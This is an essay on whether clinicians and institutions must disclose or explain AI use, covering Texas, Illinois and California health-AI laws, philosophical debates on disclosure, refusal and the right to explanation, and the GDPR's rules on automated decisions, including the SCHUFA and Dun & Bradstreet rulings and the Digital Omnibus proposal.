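Texas went further with the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025. It lets health-care practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommending a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's records, but they "must disclose" this to their patients. Practitioners may use AI only if they review the records it creates, and this review doesn't remove the duty to disclose. The radiologist would therefore have to tell the woman about the software even after reading the scan carefully.

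The Texas statute doesn't say when or how a doctor must disclose AI use, as the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes. It also doesn't define "diagnostic purposes", so it may apply even to a doctor who asks a general AI search tool what could cause a symptom. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing one.

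A second Texas law took effect in January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a provider must make a disclosure if AI is used "in relation to health care service or treatment", by the first day of the service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The law does not exempt output that a clinician has reviewed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reads the law as a duty to tell patients about AI used in their diagnosis or treatment.

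The drafting is awkward, though. The law has health-care providers give the same disclosure that government agencies must give people using their chatbots, which is that the person "is interacting with" an AI system. A woman whose scan goes through software in another room isn't interacting with that software. Holland & Knight's reading makes more sense of the reference to treatment, but a provider could argue that the law covers only AI that patients interact with. Only the attorney general, not patients, can sue under the law, and only after giving the provider 60 days to fix the problem.

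Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy sets a more demanding rule. According to the article abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law requires disclosure of the specific tool and its purpose, and a line about AI in a general intake form isn't enough. But its definitions exclude physicians, so it covers a psychiatric nurse with advanced training and not a psychiatrist.

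California's latest laws regulate diagnostic software but do not focus on what patients know. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979 on 30 September, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. A companion law, Senate Bill 503, requires these providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce biased effects. Developers must also give providers documents on how they tested a system and what data they trained it on. Both laws exclude most software for appointments and payments.

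Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* describes duties between developers, hospitals and clinicians under these two laws, but no duty to tell the patient. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* describes another bill from the same session, which proposed giving a written notice about such software to the clinicians using it rather than to patients.

The new laws could still affect an informed consent claim. If Assembly Bill 1979 works, fewer doctors will simply follow the software, so one of the situations in which Cohen thought a duty to disclose was most plausible will arise less often. Senate Bill 503 could instead strengthen a claim. A hospital will find it harder to argue that it had nothing material to tell a patient if it has received a document saying its scan software was tested on few patients like her.

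## Is there a moral duty to tell people?

Many writers on medical ethics think that a doctor who keeps quiet about using AI treats the patient badly, even if the law allows it. Ursin and colleagues have written that this silence "may amount to a form of deceit". The philosopher Joshua Hatherley quotes them in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* as an example of the usual view, which he calls the disclosure thesis. According to this thesis, clinicians have an ethical duty to tell patients when they use machine learning (AI that learns patterns from data), and deserve blame if they don't.

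Hatherley rejects the thesis. He asks only whether a doctor who fails to tell patients has done something wrong, not whether telling them would be wise or kind. He covers only software that informs a clinician's decision, such as the software that marks the chest scan, and that stops learning before hospitals use it. He identifies four arguments for a duty to disclose, based on risk, rights, materiality and autonomy, and thinks they all fail.

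### Risk

Maximilian Kiener and others argue that doctors should tell patients about AI because of the dangers it brings. As Hatherley summarizes their case, an attacker could make the software misread an image by changing it too subtly for anyone to notice. Software that worked well in one hospital may do worse in another, or get worse over time. It may also be less accurate for some ethnic groups. A doctor could easily miss these problems, because she often can't see how the software reached its answer and because people pay less attention to automated systems as they get used to them.

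Hatherley thinks the danger from altered images is exaggerated. The most likely motive for altering one is insurance fraud, and even simple detectors catch most attempts. Ransomware has shut down operating theatres and harmed patients, yet nobody asks doctors to warn patients about it. He argues that hospitals should restrict, fix or stop using unreliable software. They could first test software on their own patients without using the results in care, then keep checking for bias and falling accuracy. Asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the people who can reduce it.

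This argument is persuasive for risks that a hospital can remove, but some risks remain after it has done all it reasonably can. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 10 of every 100 lung cancers, whatever the patient's ethnicity. With the software, they miss 4 of 100 in white patients and 9 of 100 in Black patients. Withdrawing the software would make both groups worse off. Keeping it leaves Black patients with more than twice white patients' risk of a missed cancer, and a Black patient who knew this might reasonably ask for a second reading. So part of the risk argument still holds, but it supports telling patients about a known weakness in the software rather than about the use of AI in general.

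Hatherley also objects that doctors have biases of their own, which nobody expects them to disclose. Kiener replies that a biased algorithm is more dangerous because its errors are harder to spot. Ploug and Holm add that training, teamwork and the threat of lawsuits help keep doctors' biases in check. Hatherley doubts that these checks work well, and points to evidence that experts often distrust algorithms and prefer their own judgement. Pruski (2024) takes a similar view in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*. He notes that doctors' training has neglected how skin conditions look on darker skin, and sees no reason for a stricter consent process just because software has the same fault.

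This doesn't settle whether the software's bias or the radiologist's does more harm, but the software's is easier to measure. A hospital can run its software on a thousand old scans and count the errors for each group, whereas few radiologists could state their own error rates by ethnicity. The hospital can disclose only what it knows, but if it did have such figures for a radiologist, consistency would require it to treat them the same way as the software's.

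### A right to refuse

In 2020 the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Patients can refuse only what they know about, so this right seems to imply a duty to tell them. Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of the right, which covers only diagnosis by AI alone, from a strong version, which covers any use of AI. Only the strong version would cover the woman with the chest scan, because a radiologist also reads her scan.

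One of Ploug and Holm's grounds is a right to act on "rational concerns about the future". For a concern to qualify, the patient must be able to give a consistent explanation of how society might end up in a bad state, and the explanation must fit the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. For example, she might fear that AI will outmatch doctors or that a monopoly will come to control diagnosis.

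Hatherley replies that this would let patients refuse far too much. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers limit costs partly by controlling treatment, but patients have no right to be treated outside it. He also thinks the strong right will become impractical as manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray, MRI and ECG machines, because hospitals would have to maintain a second set of equipment without it. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients could then demand less AI rather than none, but Hatherley thinks this concession weakens the reason for having the right.

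The right can be defended on other grounds. A reply to Ploug and Holm, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), keeps the right but drops the test of rational concern, which would have hospitals judging each patient's ideology or religion. Patients can already refuse care for poor reasons. Pruski gives the example of someone who fears that AI will turn them into the Borg, the half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, and thinks doctors must respect even that refusal if the patient has the capacity to decide. Ploug and Holm also had other reasons for the right, including bias and the doctor's role in helping patients act on their own values. The managed-care example doesn't answer these reasons, because it mainly shows that refusing one kind of care doesn't entitle a person to another.

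Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, apply this distinction to large language models, AI systems that produce text. A patient who asks her doctor not to enter her details into an outside company's system makes a negative claim, because she is asking the doctor to refrain from something. If she asks the hospital to run a separate service without AI, she makes a positive claim on its staff and money, which is harder to justify. They suggest that the doctor find out what worries the patient, stop using AI where it can safely be avoided, and explain any drawbacks of going without it, such as a slower review. They also think patients from groups missing from the test data may have good reason to refuse.

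The World Health Organization goes further in guidance that Pruski quotes, saying hospitals should not deny essential services to people who withhold consent to AI. Armitage (2024), in *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice*, would also require doctors to tell patients when a language model will influence their care and to have an alternative ready for those who object. Pruski doubts that hospitals can always promise an alternative. He thinks that if AI became clearly better than unaided doctors, demanding care without it would be like demanding bloodletting.

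*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* says that the right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. For the chest scan there usually is one, because radiologists can still read images without AI. That may change. A respondent quoted in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a survey pilot, wondered what would happen if AI reporting became normal and people lost the skill or were no longer available to do it. Until then, the right to refuse gives hospitals that are willing to offer a reading without AI a decent reason to tell patients before a scan. Telling a patient is still useful if the hospital won't offer one, since she may be able to go elsewhere.

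A right to a second opinion might last longer, because it doesn't require anyone to keep AI out of the first reading. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue for such a right but say that the second opinion need not come from a doctor. Holm (2024), in slides for a talk in Basel, says that patients should at least know that AI was involved and how, and adds rights to contest a diagnosis, get a second opinion and refuse AI.

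### Materiality

According to Hatherley, Findley and colleagues propose a more empirical test of materiality than the courts use. Under this test, a fact is probably material if a substantial number of patients would change their decision on hearing it. They expect the use of AI to qualify, because many people have strong feelings about AI and tend to distrust algorithms even when the algorithms do better than people.

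Hatherley accepts Cohen's point that doctors draw on many things they needn't mention, and also objects to counting patients' preferences at all. In a homophobic society, many patients might leave a doctor after learning that he was gay, but that would not give him a duty to tell them. This seems to defeat the test as Findley and colleagues state it. But a doctor's sexuality is private and has no bearing on how he reads a scan, whereas the software affects the reading and has no private life to protect. Patients' preferences could still count when they concern something that affects their care.

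Hatherley's other two objections depend more on evidence. He points out that people who distrust algorithms may still trust a doctor who uses one. He knew of no evidence to the contrary, though experiments could supply it. He also argues that distrust of a more accurate tool is irrational, so a "reasonable" patient wouldn't act on it. That is fair if the tool is more accurate for her. But if the developer tested it on few people like her, she doesn't know that it is, and her caution may be reasonable.

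Pruski defends a duty to disclose on different grounds. He agrees with Hatherley that AI doesn't become a risk of the procedure just because a patient dislikes it. But he thinks an honest doctor should care about a patient's own reasons for objecting to AI, such as protecting human jobs, even when most people don't share them. The doctor must answer truthfully if such a patient asks about AI, but a patient who doesn't know that doctors use it won't think to ask. Pruski therefore suggests that, for now, it is prudent to tell patients when AI plays a substantial part in their diagnosis or treatment.

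This argument avoids the problem of the gay doctor because it applies however many patients object. It assumes that patients are unaware of the AI, though, and Pruski expects the need for notice to fade as AI becomes ordinary. Doctors' use of AI has grown quickly since he wrote, and AI is no longer rare in American hospitals. But his reason depends on what patients expect, and most American adults still don't know of any AI in their own care, so it probably still holds in the United States.

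Telling patients about AI also has drawbacks. Pruski notes that these conversations take up scarce time, and that some patients who know their fear of AI is irrational might prefer to benefit from the technology without hearing about it.

### Autonomy and honesty

The fourth and last argument starts from the values built into software. IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured cancer treatments that would prolong life over those that would best preserve its quality, and some patients would choose the opposite. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses meant to control blood sugar, although tight control can cause dangerous lows. Even the chest-scan software involves such a choice, because if its maker sets it to mark fainter shadows, it will catch more cancers but also send more healthy people for tests.

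Defenders of this argument also worry that a doctor won't be able to tell a patient why she has one disease rather than another if the diagnosis came from software that nobody can interpret. Hatherley has a good answer, which is that telling the patient about the software wouldn't help, because the doctor still couldn't give her reasons.

He replies that textbooks contain values too, and that the software only advises. He says the threat to autonomy is negligible as long as the doctor knows which values the software contains and discusses the options responsibly. This assumes a lot, since an oncologist who doesn't know that the software ranks treatments by survival might present its first choice as simply the best. To correct this, she needs to tell the patient that one treatment offers more time and another a better quality of life, but she could do so without mentioning the software. The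 patient therefore has a strong claim to hear about the trade-off, and a weaker one to hear where the ranking came from.

Ursin's remark about deceit suggests a further argument from honesty, which Hatherley does not treat separately. Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, warn that patients may take secrecy for disrespect or self-interest. A radiologist who doesn't mention her software isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. But a doctor comes much closer to deceit if he sends a warm, personal letter that software wrote and nobody read, knowing that the patient will think he wrote it. None of Hatherley's objections defeats the duty not to exploit a patient's false belief, but this duty covers far fewer cases than the disclosure thesis.

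### Can disclosure be a shield from blame?

Hatherley also thinks a duty to disclose could do harm. Clinicians, hospitals and developers might use it to avoid blame for a bad system, or come to think it's acceptable to use one because they told the patient. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) have a similar concern in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, such as cutting a person open. But it can't make up for a lack of evidence that a diagnostic tool works, and patients can't assess the evidence themselves.

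They distinguish AI that a patient can sensibly choose, such as a chatbot that screens her for depression before a therapy appointment, from AI that is part of how the hospital runs. A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may run on everyone's records, and usually neither patient nor doctor can opt out. Hospitals could mention it in the forms patients sign on arrival, but few patients read those forms, and those who refuse to sign may be unable to get care there. One participant in the *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* pilot also feared that consent would shift responsibility from professionals to patients.

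Experiments are needed to determine whether institutions behave worse after disclosing. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that they should say nothing, because a legislature could require notice and also provide that notice excuses nobody. Silence can also protect institutions. A patient who doesn't know that software helped read her scan can't mention it in a complaint, so the hospital may hear less about its mistakes.

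A hospital is more likely to shift risk onto a patient when it asks for her consent than when it gives her notice. She doesn't have to agree to anything when she is told, "Software will mark possible problems on your scan." But if the hospital has her sign a statement such as "I accept that the software may be wrong," it is asking her to take on a risk that it can judge and she can't.

### Tools that nobody mentions

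Doctors don't usually tell patients about the computers that read their heart traces (ECGs), so it isn't obvious why they should mention AI. Pruski adds the examples of automatic blood analysers, monitors that calculate how much blood the heart pumps during surgery, and ventilators that adjust themselves. A patient interviewed for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study about stroke care, took the same view: "You don't ask the patient whether the doctor is allowed to use computers".

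Some older medical devices interpret data, as AI does, while others, such as blood analysers, only measure something. An automatic ECG reader suggests what is wrong with the heart, and a doctor agrees or disagrees, much as the radiologist does with the marks on the scan. So interpreting data doesn't make AI different in kind, and it is hard to find a principle that would require doctors to disclose AI but not ECG readers. The comparison could also show that doctors should have been telling patients about ECG readers all along, since nobody asked patients to agree to not being told.

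A better case for a difference in kind arises when software replaces a clinician's judgement. Pruski describes software that diagnoses blood clots, so that staff with no training in diagnosing them can use it. He also mentions that, in English law, a vet who operated on a person could face a charge of battery even if a surgeon had allowed it and the operation went perfectly. So patients can have a legitimate interest in who treats them, whatever the result. Yet Pruski thinks that if the UK's health-assessment body found that patients did better with the clot software, it would be odd to require disclosure of its use, and doctors should instead warn patients about the risks of care without it. This is somewhat at odds with the vet example, although in his scenario an expert body has tested the software for this particular job, and nobody has done that for the vet.

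AI may also differ from other medical equipment in risk. Patients can trust a blood analyser they know nothing about because regulators and accreditors check the equipment, the laboratory and its staff. Medical AI can pass its initial tests and then perform worse on a different hospital's patients. Regular local checks would reduce this difference in risk, so it depends on how well hospitals supervise AI rather than on AI itself. Where they supervise it badly, restricting or withdrawing it, as Hatherley advises, is better than notifying patients.

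The remaining reason to notify patients is novelty. Few would be surprised that a machine tests their blood, but many might be surprised that software looks at their scan before the radiologist does. Novelty matters because it affects what patients think they are agreeing to, but it is temporary. For an ordinary scan, it supports a brief general notice now and perhaps none in twenty years. The reasons for answering a patient's questions truthfully, and for telling her about known weaknesses that affect her, will not fade in the same way.

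### When the person can't walk away

The man who needs a car to get to work and the woman who needs help at home have less choice than a patient, who can often go to another doctor. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh builds her argument in *The Right to Explanation* around people in their position. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. Her modern example is Washington, D.C., which introduced a model in 2009 to score teachers and used the results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the decisions.

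Vredenburgh thinks that such people lack *informed self-advocacy*, her term for the abilities to represent their interests to those who make the rules, to plan their behaviour to meet the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. An institution can be non-voluntary because it has coercive power or because it controls something that people can't reasonably do without.

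On the theory of rights she uses, an important interest grounds a right only if the interest is under threat, the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and the burden would be tolerable. A complicated bureaucracy can threaten the interest as badly as opaque software does, so the right she defends isn't specific to AI. It is a right to an explanation, not a right to be told that an institution used software.

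Something less than an explanation, such as evidence that something went wrong, might be enough. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father like him, and a red score would mean little to them. They need to know why the employer thinks the test is a good way to choose people before they can see what might be wrong with it.

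To limit the burden, she asks institutions to explain the general rules behind a decision rather than every step of the calculation. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how useful this can be. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a farm worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other 13. The system would treat her as having earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and might send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge such mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own file.

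Vredenburgh accepts that many people would struggle to use even a simple explanation, so she thinks institutions should also provide free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing. She also accepts that an explanation is of little use without an appeals process.

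### The case against a right to explanation

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of automated decisions. They find each of the most popular versions of this right, including a right to an explanation of a particular decision or of a whole automated system, unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what matters than some alternative. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support a right.

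The complaint about singling out automated decisions doesn't apply to Vredenburgh, since she would require explanations from human officials too. The critics' claim that other methods work better is stronger, and others support it. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that gives them only the illusion of a remedy. They would keep individual rights but put more effort into impact assessments, court review and agencies that act on people's behalf. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the kind of explanation people want, and considers judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

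Cordasco and Véliz (2026) challenge Vredenburgh's starting point. They argue that an explanation must be true and checkable to help people advocate for themselves. In some decisions, however, nobody can list the right criteria in advance, and decision-makers who must give checkable reasons will decide less accurately. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require one in some cases. Kim and Routledge, who start from trust, are more favourable to a right in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. They reject the idea that informed consent is complete once a person has agreed, which leaves room for a duty to explain afterwards.

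### The loan and the home care

Suppose the man who wanted a car loan suspects that the lender discriminates. An explanation of his own refusal won't tell him much, because the pattern would show up only across many applicants. An audit would work better, as Karlan and Kugelberg's argument suggests. But if a clerk recorded that he had been in his job for two months instead of two years, an audit of the whole system could easily miss the error. He would spot it as soon as the lender told him it had refused him because he hadn't been in his job long enough.

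Errors like this may well be rare. If one refusal in 50 rests on such an error, 49 explanations out of 50 will correct nothing. But the lender doesn't know which applicant has the wrong file, so it can't explain only to that applicant. A short statement of reasons is a small burden compared with a wrongly refused loan, so rarity alone seems a weak objection here. It would be a stronger objection to a right to a long, individual account of how the model worked.

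The borrower also wants to know how to get a loan next time. Vredenburgh would have the lender tell him what generally helps people repay and which of those things its rules favour, rather than only which changes would have raised his score. He is then less likely to waste effort on something that improves his score but not his finances. How much explanation he is owed depends partly on his other options. Vredenburgh says individual explanations matter less where banks have to use several different scoring models. If every lender uses the same score, the borrower can't escape a mistake by applying elsewhere.

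The home-care claimant has a stronger case. She can't switch to another agency, and she may be unable to wash or dress without the ten hours she has lost. Advice on changing her behaviour would be little help, because she can't become more disabled to qualify. She needs a way to correct mistakes, and ideally she would have had a say in the formula before the state adopted it. For high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out systems so opaque that people have no chance to understand how to meet the rules.

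Cordasco and Véliz's objection is also weaker here. If the state sets out in advance how many hours people get for each need, the agency should be able to give its reasons without making the decision less accurate. The objection is stronger for lending, because a lender may learn from its data which facts predict repayment.

Sending the claimant a copy of her assessment so she can look for errors would be better than nothing, but she might not know which of the hundred answers reduced her hours. She might also find that every answer was correct and that the formula gave too little weight to one of her needs. For her, the fact that a formula set her hours is part of the explanation, because if she didn't know that, she might challenge only the assessor's answers.

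## What does the GDPR require for automated decisions?

In the European Union, people already have a legal right to part of the explanation that Vredenburgh wants for them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, controls what organisations do with information about people. Its rules on explanation and human review mostly cover *solely automated decisions*, meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects made without meaningful human involvement. This definition doesn't depend on whether the software is AI. It can include decisions made by a simple points formula and exclude those that a person makes with advice from a very sophisticated model.

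Suppose the patient, the borrower and the home-care claimant all live in the EU.

### Before the decision

When an organisation collects data from a person, Article 13 requires it to say who it is and why it wants the data. If it will make solely automated decisions, Article 13(2)(f) also requires it to say so, to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to describe the likely consequences. The man who wants a car loan should get this notice with his application form, probably in a long privacy policy. Article 14(2)(g) puts the same duty on organisations that get the data from another source, such as a credit agency that collects payment records from banks. These organisations normally have up to a month to tell him.

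In 2018 the EU's data protection regulators published guidelines on automated decisions. In one of their examples, a lender could list the main facts it considers and say why each is relevant. These facts could include the answers on the application form, the applicant's record with earlier accounts, and public records of fraud or insolvency.

After the refusal, he has a right under Article 15(1)(h) to the same information on request. The lender normally has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex, and usually can't charge him. He can also get a copy of his data, where he might spot a clerk's mistake about his time in the job even without an explanation of the decision.

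### The ban and its exceptions

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this as a ban in principle, although the wording suggests that a person has to claim the right. A lender can therefore break the rule even if no applicant objects.

The article has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if:

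- this is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it;
- the person explicitly consents.

Regulators have read "necessary" strictly. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications a week, and its ten loan officers can each read 20 a day. The officers could read all 1,000 in a five-day week, so a regulator might well decide that full automation is convenient but not necessary. The 2018 guidelines leave more room for automation when an employer gets tens of thousands of applications for one job and has no practical way to sift them by hand.

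A lender that relies on the contract exception or on consent must let the applicant have a person at the lender intervene, give his view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, as is likely for a benefits agency, Article 22 requires only that the statute contain suitable safeguards. The home-care claimant's right to human review could therefore depend on how her country's legislature wrote the benefits law.

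The rules are stricter for health and other sensitive data. An organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a contract isn't enough. The claimant's assessment contains a lot of health data, so her agency would have to meet this test if nobody reviewed the formula's result.

### Why a signed diagnosis usually falls outside

Article 22 rarely helps patients like the woman with the chest scan, because a radiologist reads the image and signs the report. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, for example, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had dismissed several drivers by solely automated decisions, because the staff involved had played little more than a symbolic part. But a radiologist who studies each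 scan and forms her own view easily meets the standard, even if the software changes her mind about 8 in every 1,000 patients.

The duties in Articles 13 to 15 to describe a decision's logic also refer to Article 22. They apply "at least" to solely automated decisions, so a lawyer could argue that they sometimes reach further. But a hospital has no clear duty to tell the woman that software marked her scan. She might find out indirectly, because if the hospital sends her images to an outside software company, it must tell her what kinds of organisation receive her data.

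If the software instead cleared normal scans without a radiologist opening them, a letter telling her she is healthy would be a solely automated decision based on health data, and a significant one if she had cancer. The hospital would need her explicit consent or a law allowing such decisions.

### Two kinds of consent

That explicit consent is different from consent to treatment, because it lets an organisation use the woman's data in a particular way, whereas agreeing to a scan lets the hospital scan her body. She could have the scan and refuse a fully automated reading, and her signature on the hospital's procedure form wouldn't count as explicit consent to one. The hospital doesn't normally need GDPR consent to store her images or have a radiologist use software on them, because the regulation separately allows health-care providers to use health data for diagnosis and treatment.

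The legal tests differ too. Explicit consent requires a clear statement about a specific use of data, and the patient must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. The hospital must prove that she consented. A data protection regulator can also act without proof of materiality or causation, which most informed consent claims about AI fail to establish.

GDPR consent must also be freely given, which limits its use outside medicine. The home-care claimant can hardly consent freely to automation if the alternative is no help with washing and dressing. The GDPR's *recitals*, introductory paragraphs that explain the law but create no duties, warn against relying on consent where a public authority has such power over someone. A lender can more plausibly claim that the man's consent is free if it offers him a loan officer's decision instead, on the same terms and without a long delay.

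### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

Before the GDPR applied, researchers were already arguing about whether it gave people a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman (2017), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, said it effectively would. They thought a proper explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. A borrower could then learn which inputs mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

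Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining one of its decisions. They argued that Articles 13 and 14 must be about the system in general, because they normally apply before a decision is made, when nobody can explain it yet. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future.

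The GDPR mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in recital 71. The European Parliament wanted those words in the binding text, but the negotiators left them out. Wachter and colleagues took this as a sign that the legislators had decided against a right to such an explanation. They concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited right to be informed, and they wanted legislators to add more.

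Selbst and Powles (2017) defended a right to explanation in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who gets it, who probably isn't a programmer, and useful for something, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system is separate from explaining its decisions. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and gives an applicant 25 for his salary, 20 for his payment record and 5 for two months in his job. If he knows the general rule that two years in a job is worth 20 points, he can work out that the lender refused him with 50 points and would have accepted him with 65 after two years in the job.

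This is convincing for a short list of points. But if a model combines thousands of facts, nobody could do the sum by hand, and the man could have an accurate description of the system without learning why it turned him down. The drafting history also supports Wachter and colleagues. But their reading is awkward because Article 22 would let the man contest a decision without giving him the information he needs to do it.

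### SCHUFA and the score behind the refusal

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice first had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after getting a poor report from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the individual facts and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden.

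The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic to OQ because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The court in Wiesbaden had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court of Justice did not set a percentage of refusals above which a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants probably does, while one that refuses 60 and can show why its loan officers accepted the other 40 probably doesn't. The judgment did not outlaw credit scoring, but left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly authorised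 it.

The home-care claimant could try the same argument against an agency whose staff almost always approve the hours the formula sets. The argument would be less useful to the woman with the scan, because the radiologist sees the whole image as well as the software's marks, while many lenders see only the score.

### What an explanation must contain

The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), came in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least a sufficient reason for withholding it. When the customer sought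 to enforce that ruling, the court handling the enforcement asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

The Court answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the data had been different, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

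The lender could tell the car loan applicant that it had used his salary, payment record and time in his job, and that he would have passed the cut-off if he had been in the job for two years instead of two months.

The Court therefore found in Article 15 much of the right that Wachter and colleagues had said wasn't there. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people need this information to challenge a decision. But the right is narrower than Goodman and Flaxman hoped. A man who learns why he was refused a loan still can't tell whether the model treats minorities worse, and Article 15 gives him no right to an explanation if a loan officer genuinely made the decision.

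Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. If Dun & Bradstreet thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice of the EU also ruled out national laws that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company therefore can't decide alone what to withhold, although few people will bring a second court case over a €10 phone contract.

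### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR along with laws on cookies, data sharing and cybersecurity. The proposed Article 22 would replace the opening statement of a person's right with a rule that an organisation may base a significant decision solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies.

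EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. But dropping the word "right" from Article 22 wouldn't by itself allow a lender to do anything new, because the three exceptions would remain and the Court of Justice already treats the article as a ban with exceptions. The change might still influence how courts read the article in future.

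A smaller change to the contract exception probably matters more. Under the Commission's text, full automation can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The lender with 1,000 applications a week could therefore rely on the exception even if its ten loan officers could read them all. Its main remaining duty under the accompanying recital would be to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems. The man could still ask for human review afterwards, but the lender would have much less reason to involve a person before the decision.

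The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, objected to part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in June restored the article's old opening, the "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision, and kept the rights to human intervention, to give one's side and to contest the decision. But the draft apparently also kept the change that would help lenders most, since recital 38 still says that a company may automate a decision for a contract even if a human could make it.

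The member states were slow to agree. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, an update from a Czech technology association, reports that the Council took the package off its agenda in late June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that another attempt to agree failed on 7 October, before ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

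*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White's summary for privacy professionals, covers the mandate's changes on personal data, sensitive data and AI training but doesn't mention Article 22. The June draft is probably still a good guide to what the governments want on automated decisions, though they may have changed the wording since.

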